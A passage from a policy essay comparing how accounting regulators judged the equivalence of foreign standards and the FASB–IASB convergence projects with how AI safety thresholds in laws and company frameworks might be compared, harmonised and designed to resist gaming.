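CESR instead based its recommendation to accept US GAAP on the standard setters' plans. The FASB and the IASB had publicly committed to convergence, were working on the main differences and intended to issue joint standards. CESR also gave weight to the SEC's decision of the previous month. It kept the recommendation in its final advice in March (CESR, 2008). In its 2004 request, the Commission had told CESR to leave convergence projects out of the assessment.

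The forecast was too optimistic, since the joint program ended with separate standards on leases. CESR had noticed this risk and proposed that a foreign standard setter send the Commission an impact assessment with every new standard it had not issued jointly with the IASB. The Commission's regulation contained no such requirement, and CESR took this to mean that the Commission was tacitly relying on the boards to keep their rules similar.

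The 2005 list was still useful in a way CESR had not planned, because it gave the Japanese board specific differences to fix. In August 2007 the board and the IASB agreed to remove the major differences on the list by 2008 and the rest by June 2011.

### Six countries, two decisions

In its *Commission Decision of 12 December 2008* (2008), the European Commission accepted American and Japanese accounting rules from the start of 2009, and accepted those of four other countries for three years. It revisited those four countries' rules in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 11 April 2012* (2012).

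| Country | 2008 decision | 2012 decision | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accepted | No new decision needed | The boards' convergence program, and the end of reconciliation for EU companies |
| Japan | Accepted | No new decision needed | A timetable for convergence, and no reconciliation for EU companies |
| China | Accepted temporarily | Accepted | Rules already close to IFRS, then evidence that companies were applying them |
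| Canada | Accepted temporarily | Accepted | A promise to adopt IFRS, which it kept |
| South Korea | Accepted temporarily | Accepted | A promise to adopt IFRS, which it kept |
| India | Accepted temporarily | Temporary acceptance extended | A promise to adopt IFRS, which it had not kept |

China's new standards already looked very similar to IFRS, because the Chinese authorities had written most of IFRS into them with some local changes. But about 1,400 listed companies had started using them only in 2007, and CESR wanted evidence that companies and auditors were applying them properly. It did not ask for comparable evidence about the United States, where the rules differed more from IFRS. Decades of experience with US GAAP probably justified some of this greater trust, but the Commission was also keeping its side of a political agreement.

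The later evidence on China had limits too. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which replaced CESR in 2011, carried out an investigation in China that January. According to the European Commission's *State of play on convergence* (2011), ESMA drew on meetings with China's finance ministry and securities regulator, and noted improvements in how companies applied the standards. This evidence was better than a promise, but much of it came from the officials responsible for the rules.

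ESMA's visit to India went less well. ESMA found a number of differences between Indian rules and IFRS, and the Commission's staff thought India might end up with its own version of IFRS, with carve-outs for agriculture, financial instruments and real estate. The Commission changed the final date in its own regulation, then extended its temporary acceptance of Indian rules to the end of 2014. It later moved the date again, to 31 March 2016. Refusing India would have affected more companies than refusing China or South Korea. By CESR's earlier count, around 70 issuers on EU markets used Indian rules, compared with about 30 using Korean rules and 20 using Chinese ones.

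Temporary acceptance therefore put little pressure on India. It looks more successful in Canada and South Korea, which adopted IFRS on time, but both had announced their plans by March 2007, more than a year before the 2008 decision.

### Atkins and the 2007 decision

An equivalence decision can end. The EU kept the right to stop accepting a country's old national rules once that country had adopted IFRS. The Commission must also report quickly to the European Parliament and the member states' governments if another country starts requiring EU companies to reconcile their accounts.

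That could happen in the United States if the SEC reviews its 2007 decision, as its chair, Paul Atkins, threatened to do in September 2025. Atkins, who had supported the decision as a commissioner, told an OECD meeting in Paris that "one of the underlying premises" of the decision might no longer hold without secure funding for the IASB, Thomson Reuters reported.

Atkins is concerned about the IASB's sister board, which he thinks competes with the IASB for money. The IFRS Foundation set up the board in 2021 to write sustainability reporting standards. Romanek's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* quotes Atkins urging the Foundation to put financial accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues". The law firm Linklaters points out that the warning came a few days after the SEC finished collecting comments on possible new rules for foreign companies. It may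 therefore be part of a wider rethink.

The SEC's 2007 decision rested more on the IASB's process than on how closely the two rulebooks matched. Acceptance that depends on an institution can become doubtful when the institution weakens, even if none of its rules have changed. A shortage of money at the IASB can therefore matter even though it doesn't make a company's IFRS accounts harder to read.

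It is less clear whether the IASB is in trouble. *"America First" Accounting Standards?* (Davies, 2025) calls the speech a "warning shot". It reports a deficit of about 2% of income in 2024, a surplus of similar size the year before, and reserves of nearly £50 million, or about two-thirds of a year's spending. Davies, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, discloses that he was in the group that recommended creating the sustainability board. The IFRS Foundation's *Trustees discuss strategic priorities transformation programme* (2025) gives Atkins more support. Only just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require IFRS help to fund the IASB, and the sustainability board's start-up funding runs out in 2026. The Foundation wants to move to a "fair share" system in which the jurisdictions that benefit also pay.

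When Atkins spoke, the Foundation was halfway through a two-year program to find long-term funding and cut costs, as it told Bloomberg Law. Andreas Barckow's term as IASB chair then ended on 30 June 2026 after the Foundation chose not to renew it, and *Outlook 2026* (Thomson Reuters, 2026) reports that the Foundation refused to explain why. *IASB will have new chair by October* (Hood, 2026) reported that a permanent successor was not expected until 1 October. In August the Foundation announced plans to strengthen both boards, according to *IFRS Foundation plans overhaul* (Cohn, 2026), so it is trying to fix its finances while keeping the board that Atkins objects to.

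If the SEC brought back reconciliation for European companies in New York, American companies in Europe could lose their exemption too. The EU accepted US GAAP partly because the SEC had dropped the requirement.

### Equivalence in AI law

California's SB 53 has a small equivalence clause of its own. It covers incident reporting and leaves out thresholds. Under the section that Counsel Stack reproduces, developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The clause lets a developer follow a federal rule instead, in four steps:

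1. The Office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal document.
3. California treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it does so. If it fails to follow the document, it breaks California law.
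4. If the federal document no longer meets the conditions, the Office must revoke the designation.

This is stricter than the EU's arrangement for accounting in that revocation is compulsory. The third step also requires a developer that chooses to follow federal guidance under this clause to keep to it, even if the guidance is voluntary.

However, the section doesn't define "substantially equivalent" or require regular reviews. If a federal rule gave developers 20 days to report but covered more kinds of incident, the Office would have to decide whether the wider coverage made up for the extra five days. The federal rule also wouldn't have to require developers to send reports to California. Each year, the Office must publish an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the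 Business and Professions Code*. If developers reported only to the federal government, California might have much less to summarize. Investors lost information in a similar way when the SEC stopped requiring reconciliations.

Keeping two sets of rules equivalent would be hard if only one could change easily. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), argues that California can update its law fairly quickly, while changing a federal law can take years. The group wants any federal version to let an agency adjust which developers the law covers and which incidents they must report. Without that power, a federal rule that matched California's when the Office designated it could fall behind within a year or two.

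The clause is also limited to federal rules. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026), but California can't use the clause to accept a report made under either state's law or under European law.

Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the developer of a model with systemic risk can rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its duties until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Following such a standard would give the developer a legal presumption of compliance, which is stronger than what the code offers. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

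None of this amounts to accepting another jurisdiction's rules. A developer could offer the framework it wrote for California as its alternative way of complying with EU rules, but the Commission would then be judging only that company's safeguards, and its decision would not cover other developers that follow SB 53. OpenAI has avoided the question by writing a single document for both California and the EU.

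### An outcome test for AI thresholds

The EU's investor test could be adapted for AI thresholds, with safeguards taking the place of investment decisions:

*Two thresholds for the same risk are equivalent if, given the same evidence, they would require comparable safeguards for the same models at the same time.*

A regulator deciding whether to accept a foreign threshold could use a weaker, one-way test, checking only that the threshold always requires at least as much as its own, and at least as early. California's "or stricter" works this way. In accounting, a stricter rule can mislead investors as much as a looser one, as Daimler-Benz's hidden reserves did, but a safety regulator loses little if a foreign rule makes a developer act early.

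Suppose a regulator with rule A is considering whether to accept rule B, and applies both to four imaginary models.

| Model | Rule A requires safeguards | Rule B requires safeguards | Can the regulator accept B's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | From March | From March | Yes |
| X | No | From May | Yes, B is stricter |
| Y | From March | From June | No, B is three months late |
| Z | From June | No | No, B misses the model |

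Even a three-month delay can matter. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after first warning that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities, so a rule requiring safeguards three months later would not have applied until well after the release.

Several pairs of thresholds would fail the test, including the EU's and California's compute thresholds, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's speed tests for automated research. OpenAI's two documents would probably pass for biological and chemical weapons, because their tiers are nearly identical and should apply to the same models even though the documents define serious harm differently. The test would separate differences that matter in practice from some that only look important, as CESR wanted its own approach to do.

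Running it properly would take more evidence than regulators now have.

- **The same test results for every model.** Published verdicts aren't enough, because each already includes a company's own standard of proof. A trusted tester would have to apply both rules to the full results, including confidential ones.
- **Models close to the thresholds.** Any two sensible rules will agree that a small, old model is harmless, so a thousand such models would prove nothing.
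- **Dates.** The tester would need to know when each rule required action, including for models that a company was using only internally.
- **The safeguards themselves.** Two rules might apply to the same model on the same day, with one requiring a halt to development and the other a few more filters.
- **Records of how developers applied the rules.** CESR asked for this evidence from China, and it matters at least as much when developers judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold.

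The hardest problem may be finding enough suitable models. If two rules disagreed about one model in ten, a test of ten models would still have a 35% chance of showing no disagreement. Being 95% confident that the true rate was below one in ten would require 29 models without a disagreement. Few models come close to any given threshold, and those that do often belong to the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

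For the highest thresholds, such as help with entirely new biological weapons, there may be no suitable models. A regulator would then have to compare the wording, try both rules on invented test results, or trust a promise to converge. Temporary acceptance would make sense in that case, but India's case suggests that the regulator should decide in advance what happens if the other side misses the deadline.

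It would also have to repeat the test whenever either rule changed. Anthropic's policy alone changed several times in the first half of 2026. CESR's old proposal would help, because anyone who changed an accepted threshold would have to send the regulator an assessment of which models the new version would treat differently.

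## Writing one standard together, and words that keep different meanings

An equivalence decision leaves both rulebooks in place, so someone has to keep checking that they still match. The FASB and the IASB tried to avoid that checking by writing the same standards. Their last three big projects, on revenue, leases and loan losses, had very different outcomes.

### How the boards worked

After the Norwalk meeting in 2002, the boards began by comparing their existing standards, and one would adopt the other's rule if it looked better. In 2006, for example, the IASB adopted most of the American standard on reporting by business segment. But a board could spend years matching a rule that itself needed replacing, so the boards agreed in 2006 to write a new standard together where neither had a good one.

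On a joint project, staff from both boards prepared the papers, and the members debated them in joint meetings and published drafts for comment. Each board still voted separately and issued its own standard, so a common standard needed a majority on both boards, and either board could withdraw.

The boards also tried to agree on a conceptual framework, a document that defines basic terms such as "asset". According to FM magazine's *New mechanisms eyed by FASB, IASB in long march toward global comparability* (2013), they finished two chapters in 2010 and then dropped the project to focus on individual standards. The FASB's chairman, Leslie Seidman, still hoped that the remaining differences would become trivial, "sort of like American English and the Queen's English". The comparison also fits in a way she may not have intended, because British and American speakers use some of the same words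 for different things.

### Revenue

Both boards wanted to replace their own revenue rules. US GAAP had separate rules for software, real estate and other industries, which could treat similar sales differently. IFRS had two main standards that gave little help with complicated contracts. The boards received almost 1,000 letters about their first joint draft in 2010, published a second in 2011, and issued nearly identical standards in May 2014.

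Under these standards, a company works out what it has promised a customer, divides the price among the promises, and records each share of the price as revenue when it delivers what it promised. Suppose a phone company charges €960 for a two-year contract that includes a "free" phone. Sold separately, the phone would cost €300 and the service €900, so the phone accounts for a quarter of the total value. The company records a quarter of €960, or €240, when it hands over the phone, and then €30 a month for the service.

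Neither board had to give up a rule it was proud of, which probably explains much of the success. The boards also set up a joint group to discuss problems companies had in applying the standard. Even so, they issued separate, slightly different clarifications in 2016.

### Leases

Under the old rules, a company could rent its offices or aircraft for years without showing most of the future payments as debt. In 2005 SEC staff estimated that American listed companies had about $1.25 trillion of such commitments. Both boards thought these should be on the balance sheet, and their 2016 standards required companies to include nearly all leases longer than a year.

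The IASB and the FASB disagreed about how to record the yearly expense of a lease. The IASB treated every lease as a purchase financed with a loan, so the company records depreciation on the asset and interest on the debt. Interest is highest at the start, when the company owes most. The FASB kept this treatment for leases that resemble purchases, but let companies spread the cost of most others evenly over the lease term.

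The table below uses a three-year office lease with payments of €100,000 at the end of each year and an interest rate of 5%. Under both standards, the company starts with a debt of about €272,300.

| Year | Expense under IFRS | Expense under US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €104,400 | €100,000 |
| 2 | €100,100 | €100,000 |
| 3 | €95,500 | €100,000 |
| Total | €300,000 | €300,000 |

The boards' joint 2010 draft proposed the front-loaded expense for all leases. Many companies objected that a tenant gets the same use out of an office every year, and the boards' second draft, in 2013, split leases into two types. In 2014 the IASB returned to a single treatment, which it considered simpler. The FASB kept two types, an approach close to its old rules, partly because it would cost companies less to apply. The FASB's standard therefore still needs a test to sort leases, with percentages that many companies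 use as a guide.

Agreement on the balance sheet was still useful, because an investor can now see roughly how much any airline owes on its leased aircraft, whichever accounting standard it follows. The equivalent for AI would be for developers and jurisdictions to agree on which tests to run, even if they judge the results differently.

### Loan losses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, both rulebooks generally let a bank record a loss on a loan only once there was evidence that something had gone wrong. Critics said this made banks record losses too late, and in 2009 the G20 governments pressed the boards to find a common solution. The boards agreed that banks should record losses they expected, but could not agree on how many years of expected losses to count.

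The IASB's 2014 standard requires a bank to start by counting expected losses from defaults that could happen in the next 12 months. If the risk of default has increased "significantly" since the bank made the loan, the bank must count expected losses over the loan's whole life. The FASB's 2016 standard requires banks to count expected lifetime losses from the first day.

Suppose a bank makes €1 million of new loans and loses half the money on any loan that defaults. It expects 1% of the loans to default within a year and 4% over their lives.

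- IFRS: €1 million × 1% × 50% = €5,000
- US GAAP: €1 million × 4% × 50% = €20,000

The boards had been working on a common approach in which loans moved between categories as their risk grew. The FASB dropped out in 2012 after American banks, auditors and others said the approach was hard to understand, apply and audit. The IASB kept a version of it because a bank already charges interest to cover the losses it expects, so recording all of them on the first day would make a fairly priced loan look like a bad one.

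The boards also disagreed about what the allowance was for, and better drafting would not have settled that. American bank supervisors had long relied on it as a cushion against losses, while the IASB cared more about showing what the bank had earned on the loan.

The FASB removed the trigger, so it did not have to define a significant increase in risk. An AI regulator could similarly require basic safeguards for every large model, whatever its test results. Developers could no longer argue about whether a model had crossed the lowest threshold, but they would also have to pay for safeguards on harmless models.

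Anthropic's and OpenAI's first biological levels seem the most promising AI thresholds for a common text because their wording is already close. The speed tests for automated research look more like the loan-loss case, since the companies may disagree about how much acceleration is dangerous.

### Two meanings of "probable"

Even in the shared revenue standard, the boards define "probable" differently. A company can apply the standard to a contract only if it is probable that the customer will pay. Under IFRS, "probable" means more likely than not, or above 50%. US GAAP defines it as "likely to occur", which is a higher threshold. The FASB has never given a percentage, but accountants often suggest 75% or 80%.

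US GAAP also uses "probable" for losses from lawsuits, so a 60% chance can lead to different accounts under US GAAP and IFRS for both a sale and a lawsuit.

| What has a 60% chance of happening | IFRS | US GAAP, if "probable" means about 75% |
|---|---|---|
| A customer pays a bill of €100,000 | The company records the sale on delivery, and an allowance for the risk of non-payment | The company does not record the sale yet |
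| The company loses a lawsuit and pays €100,000 | The company records the loss | The company describes the lawsuit in its notes but does not record the loss |

The American definition makes profit lower in the first case and higher in the second, so neither rulebook is always more cautious.

The boards knew that "probable" had a different meaning in each rulebook. They kept the word in the rule on customers' payments because each definition matched existing practice and few companies sell to customers they don't expect to pay. For uncertain parts of the price, such as a bonus for finishing a building on time, a company may count the revenue only if it is confident that it won't have to reverse it later. The boards wanted to require the same level of confidence in both rulebooks, so the IASB wrote "highly probable" and the FASB wrote "probable". Anyone comparing the two texts word by word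 would see a difference in the rule on uncertain prices, where the boards intended none, and miss the difference in the rule on customers' payments.

### How accountants put numbers on words

Agreeing on a definition may not be enough, because people can still read it differently. In *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* (2003), Doupnik and Richter asked accountants in the United States and in German-speaking countries to assign percentages to expressions of uncertainty from the international standards. The groups gave significantly different numbers for some of them. Both national background and translation seemed to contribute, so giving everyone the same English text would not have removed all the differences.

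Later work found that a word's consequences can affect how people read it. Doupnik and Riccio compared Brazilian and American accountants in *The influence of conservatism and secrecy on the interpretation of verbal probability expressions in the Anglo and Latin cultural areas* (2006). The Brazilians tended to want a higher probability before recording an item that would increase profit, as the researchers had predicted from Brazil's more cautious accounting tradition. The evidence was weaker for items that would reduce profit.

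National culture can't be the whole explanation, since people within the same country disagree too. Laswad and Mak (1997), in *Interpretations of Probability Expressions by New Zealand Standard Setters*, found considerable variation in how even the country's own standard setters interpreted these words. All of these studies were surveys, so they measure what accountants say a word means. The numbers in real accounts might differ less, because firms have manuals and auditors compare one client with another.

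A fairly easy remedy is to put the number next to the word. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, assigns a range to each of its uncertainty words, such as above 90% for "very likely". In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to members of the public in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the official meanings. Their interpretations were closer to the intended ranges when the numbers appeared beside the words in the sentence. AI evaluators are not members of the public, but a threshold worded "a meaningful increase (at least double)" would presumably leave them less room to differ than one that is defined in an appendix or not at all.

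### "Meaningful", "significant" and "severe"

AI policies use several words of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) collected examples from its members' policies as of June 2025. Amazon asked whether a model gave "material" uplift over public research and existing tools, and Meta looked for "net new" outcomes. OpenAI could relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor only if this did not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google could adjust its security if a model's abilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of widely available models that had not caused severe risks.

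Suppose testers give 100 novices access to the internet, and another 100 access to both the internet and an AI model. Ten people in the first group complete a dangerous task, and 15 in the second do. Is that a meaningful increase?

- One company might say yes, because half as many people again succeeded.
- Another might say no, because the number did not double.
- A third might say that it can't tell, because a gap this small could easily arise by chance.

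All three would be reading the word reasonably.

A demanding reading of "probable" lowers profit in one place and raises it in another, but a demanding reading of "meaningful" tends to favor the developer everywhere. If only a large increase counts, a model crosses its threshold later, and the developer can more easily conclude that relaxing a safeguard does no meaningful harm. If AI evaluators are influenced by consequences as the accountants seemed to be, this is a reason to worry about letting a company interpret "meaningful" when its own release depends on the interpretation.

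"Significant" has the same weakness, but the IASB's loan-loss standard suggests a way to limit it. The standard presumes a significant increase in risk once a payment is more than 30 days late, unless the bank can show otherwise, though it gives no percentage for "significant". A biological threshold could similarly presume significant uplift whenever the group with the model succeeds twice as often as the group without it. A developer could still argue that the test was misleading, but would have to do so in public.

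"Severe" and "catastrophic" are easier to compare, since some governments and companies have put numbers on them.

| Where the word appears | Deaths or injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, "catastrophic" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, "severe" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
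| US Federal Emergency Management Agency, "catastrophic" | "Extraordinary levels" of casualties | No figure |

OpenAI's "severe" harm is larger than California's "catastrophic" harm, though the ordinary meanings of the words suggest the opposite. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard quantitative definition, and gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale damage.

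The word "threshold" also has two meanings. The Forum's report separates thresholds for what a model can do from thresholds for whether, with safeguards in place, it is safe enough to train further or release. If one company says its model is over a threshold of the first kind and another says its model is below one of the second kind, the two models could still be equally capable and equally safe. Giving the two kinds different names would be a modest but useful step toward harmonization.

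### Who is writing common AI texts

The closest thing to a common capability threshold so far also comes from the companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum. Its May 2025 brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, describes an emerging consensus among the Forum's members and outside biosafety experts on "a core biosafety threshold". No company has to adopt this threshold. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's biological thresholds still used different units, so the consensus had not produced common wording.

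Other groups have written common texts on safety, but mostly about procedures.

| Text | What it settles | Common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Each company that signs must define measurable risk tiers | No capability threshold; the 10²⁵ compute line is in the AI Act |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | The steps of managing risk | No |
| Guidance from the network of national AI institutes, July 2026 | Good practice in evaluating models | None announced |
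| OpenAI's proposal, 21 September 2026 | Subjects that international standards should cover | No |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | No |
| UK AI Security Institute's plan, 12 October 2026 | Practices that developers most urgently need | None that developers must meet |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | No |

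The drafting of the EU code most resembled a project to write an accounting standard. Independent experts wrote successive drafts, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and other participants could comment. But the EU's drafters let each company choose its own risk tiers, whereas the accounting boards argued over a single treatment of revenue. The code is closer to an accounting standard that requires every company to have a revenue policy and to write it down clearly.

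Formal standards bodies have taken a similar approach for much longer. ISO 31000 is a general standard for managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. An organization that follows them identifies its risks, analyzes them, compares them with criteria it has chosen, and deals with those it finds unacceptable. PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards* reports a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative to fit capability thresholds into this cycle, so that crossing one would automatically start a formal review. That would standardize what happens after a crossing, which differs a lot between companies, but not where the threshold is.

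The network of national AI institutes, which works on measurement, finished its first guidance on evaluations in July 2026. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

OpenAI wants to build on these institutes, and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls on the United States to lead the writing of global standards. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists three subjects for them: measuring how far AI has automated AI research, deciding which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and classifying incidents by common levels of severity. The second and third would each need a threshold that no one has written yet. Governments would decide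 whether to put the standards into law, much as countries decide whether to adopt IFRS. Within the United States, though, OpenAI also wants mandatory regulation based on capabilities. OpenAI's November proposal for common limits on training goes further than its September one but still leaves the limits to be agreed.

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" is about AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for the technology. Most AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a reader who took the title in that sense might think the accord did not yet apply to anything.

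OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
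4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Large companies control their accounts in almost the same way, with internal auditors, external auditors and an audit committee. But financial auditors check those accounts against rules that the company did not write. Under the accord, an auditor could find that a company's monitoring works perfectly even though there is no common standard for what it should treat as dangerous. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may fill this gap. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg calling the accord "a start".

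The British plan also relies on cooperation. The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and that existing practices have fallen behind. It wants to develop better practices with the industry and hopes they will later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. It would have difficulty imposing them, because it has no legal power even to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

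Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the Call set no deadlines or common risk limits. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, and the American government did not sign the Call either.

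Unlike all of these groups, the FASB and the IASB could each change their own rulebook and rely on securities regulators to make companies follow it. In AI, the developers control most of the thresholds, while the institutes and the standards bodies can only recommend changes. The US government could do more, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has not published its separate framework for the most advanced models. If that framework contains a threshold, other governments can't copy it, object to it or check whether their own is stricter.

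## Numerical lines and judgement-based definitions

Vague words such as "meaningful" let a developer interpret its own threshold. Anyone can check a numerical threshold, but companies can also design around it. American accountants adopted numerical tests for leases in 1976, and for the next four decades companies could keep a lease off their balance sheets by writing the contract to fall just short of the numbers.

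### The 90% and 75% tests

Under the 1976 standard, a company had to treat a lease as a purchase, and show the debt, if the lease met any one of four tests. Two concerned ownership: whether the company would own the asset at the end, or could then buy it cheaply. The other two were numerical:

- The payments, converted into today's money, came to at least 90% of the asset's value.
- The lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's expected useful life.

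If a lease met none of the tests, the company recorded only the rent each year and mentioned the future payments in its notes.

Suppose a company wants to lease a machine worth €1 million that should last eight years. The first draft of the contract meets both numerical tests. The company and the owner then shorten the lease by a month and replace €20,000 of the fixed rent with an hourly usage charge, which did not count towards the 90% test.

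| | First draft | Redesigned lease |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 72 months, or 75% of the machine's life | 71 months, or 74% |
| Fixed payments in today's money | €910,000, or 91% of its value | €890,000, or 89% |
| Expected charges for use | None | €20,000 |
| Debt on the balance sheet | €910,000 | None |

The company expects to pay the same €910,000 for almost the same use of the machine, but the debt no longer appears on its balance sheet. An auditor who checks the percentages has to accept this.

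SEC staff estimated in 2005 that companies had $1.25 trillion of lease commitments off their balance sheets. The estimate doesn't show how much of this companies had kept off by design, because it included many ordinary rentals that nobody had redesigned. It was also a total of future payments that had not been discounted to present value.

Clustering just below the cut-offs is hard to observe because companies published totals, not the terms of each lease. Imhoff and Thomas (1988), in *Economic Consequences of Accounting Standards*, instead looked for a shift between types of lease and found that companies moved from leases that counted as debt to leases that did not.

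For *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) collected auditors' descriptions of 515 attempts by clients to manage their reported earnings. Clients were more likely to redesign the transaction where a standard was precise, and more likely to rely on a favorable judgment where it was vague. Auditors were less likely to correct these two kinds of attempt than others.

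### The international lease rule

The international standard of the time classified a lease by whether it transferred "substantially all" the risks and rewards of owning the asset, without setting any percentages. An auditor could therefore conclude that the redesigned lease above was still, in effect, a purchase.

Some evidence suggests that companies applied judgement-based definitions more faithfully than numerical lines. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis asked experienced financial managers to classify a lease. Managers given a less precise standard were less likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet than those given numerical cut-offs. In *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (2012), Collins, Pasewark and Riley found a similar pattern in published accounts. Companies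 using US GAAP were more likely than those using IFRS to treat their leases as rentals.

Neither result is conclusive. The managers in the experiment had no real money at stake, and companies using the two rulebooks also faced different laws and regulators. Many accountants using the international standard treated 90% and 75% as rules of thumb anyway. The two boards eventually required companies to put nearly all leases on the balance sheet, which made the cut-offs much less important.

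The international rule also relied on auditors who could see the contract and refuse to approve the accounts. The principle would probably have worked less well if companies had interpreted it alone, as developers do with most AI thresholds.

### How numerical lines for AI fail

Companies have already designed AI products to stay below a numerical limit. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its restricted A100 chip with the data rate reduced to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government rewrote the rule to cover the A800.

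Developers can make similar redesigns to stay below compute thresholds. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then spend another 4 × 10²⁵ on further training. If a law counted the stages separately, neither would reach 10²⁶, although the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. California's SB 53 prevents this by adding a developer's later training to the original amount. It is harder to decide how much to count when a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. A developer can also let a finished model work for longer or make more attempts, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

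Compute thresholds also go out of date even when no one tries to avoid them. In a worked example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its June 2026 proposal for a law, writing that it might make sense to add a capability threshold over time.

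That proposal would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The spending test would cover a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in research costs, which a revenue cut-off alone would miss. But companies could dispute how much of their revenue is "AI-derived" when they include a chatbot in a larger software subscription. California counts all of a developer's revenue, including that of its affiliates, so moving sales to a subsidiary doesn't lower the total. Even so, Singer and colleagues wrote in *Trust but Verify* in November 2026 that California still had to choose which companies its law should cover.

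Lines based on benchmark scores go out of date fastest. Anthropic's May 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.8, called a system card, lists the scores at which the company considers a result notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the line is the human experts' average of 22%. Opus 4.8 scored 47%, Opus 4.7 50% and Mythos Preview 57%, so the line no longer separates one recent model from another. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, had already noted how quickly models reach the top of public biological tests.

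A benchmark's name may not fully specify the test. CyberGym measures whether a model can exploit real software flaws. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best success rate on its full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own setup. A threshold of "50% on CyberGym" would therefore need to specify the tasks and the setup.

Uplift ratios depend on the baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of Magic's cyber thresholds, which applies when a model makes finding unknown flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. Suppose finding one costs $500,000 without AI, $100,000 with last year's models and $40,000 with a new one. The new model meets the threshold if the baseline is no AI (a 12.5-fold reduction) but not if it is last year's models (a 2.5-fold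 reduction).

### Ten runs of the same test

A numerical threshold also needs a fixed number of trials. Two successes in ten runs is a 20% success rate, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. More runs with the same success rate narrow the range.

| Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
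| 10 of 50 | 20% | 10% to 34% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |

If the threshold were a 30% success rate, two successes in ten attempts would not settle whether the model was below it, while 20 in 100 would suggest, by a narrow margin, that it was.

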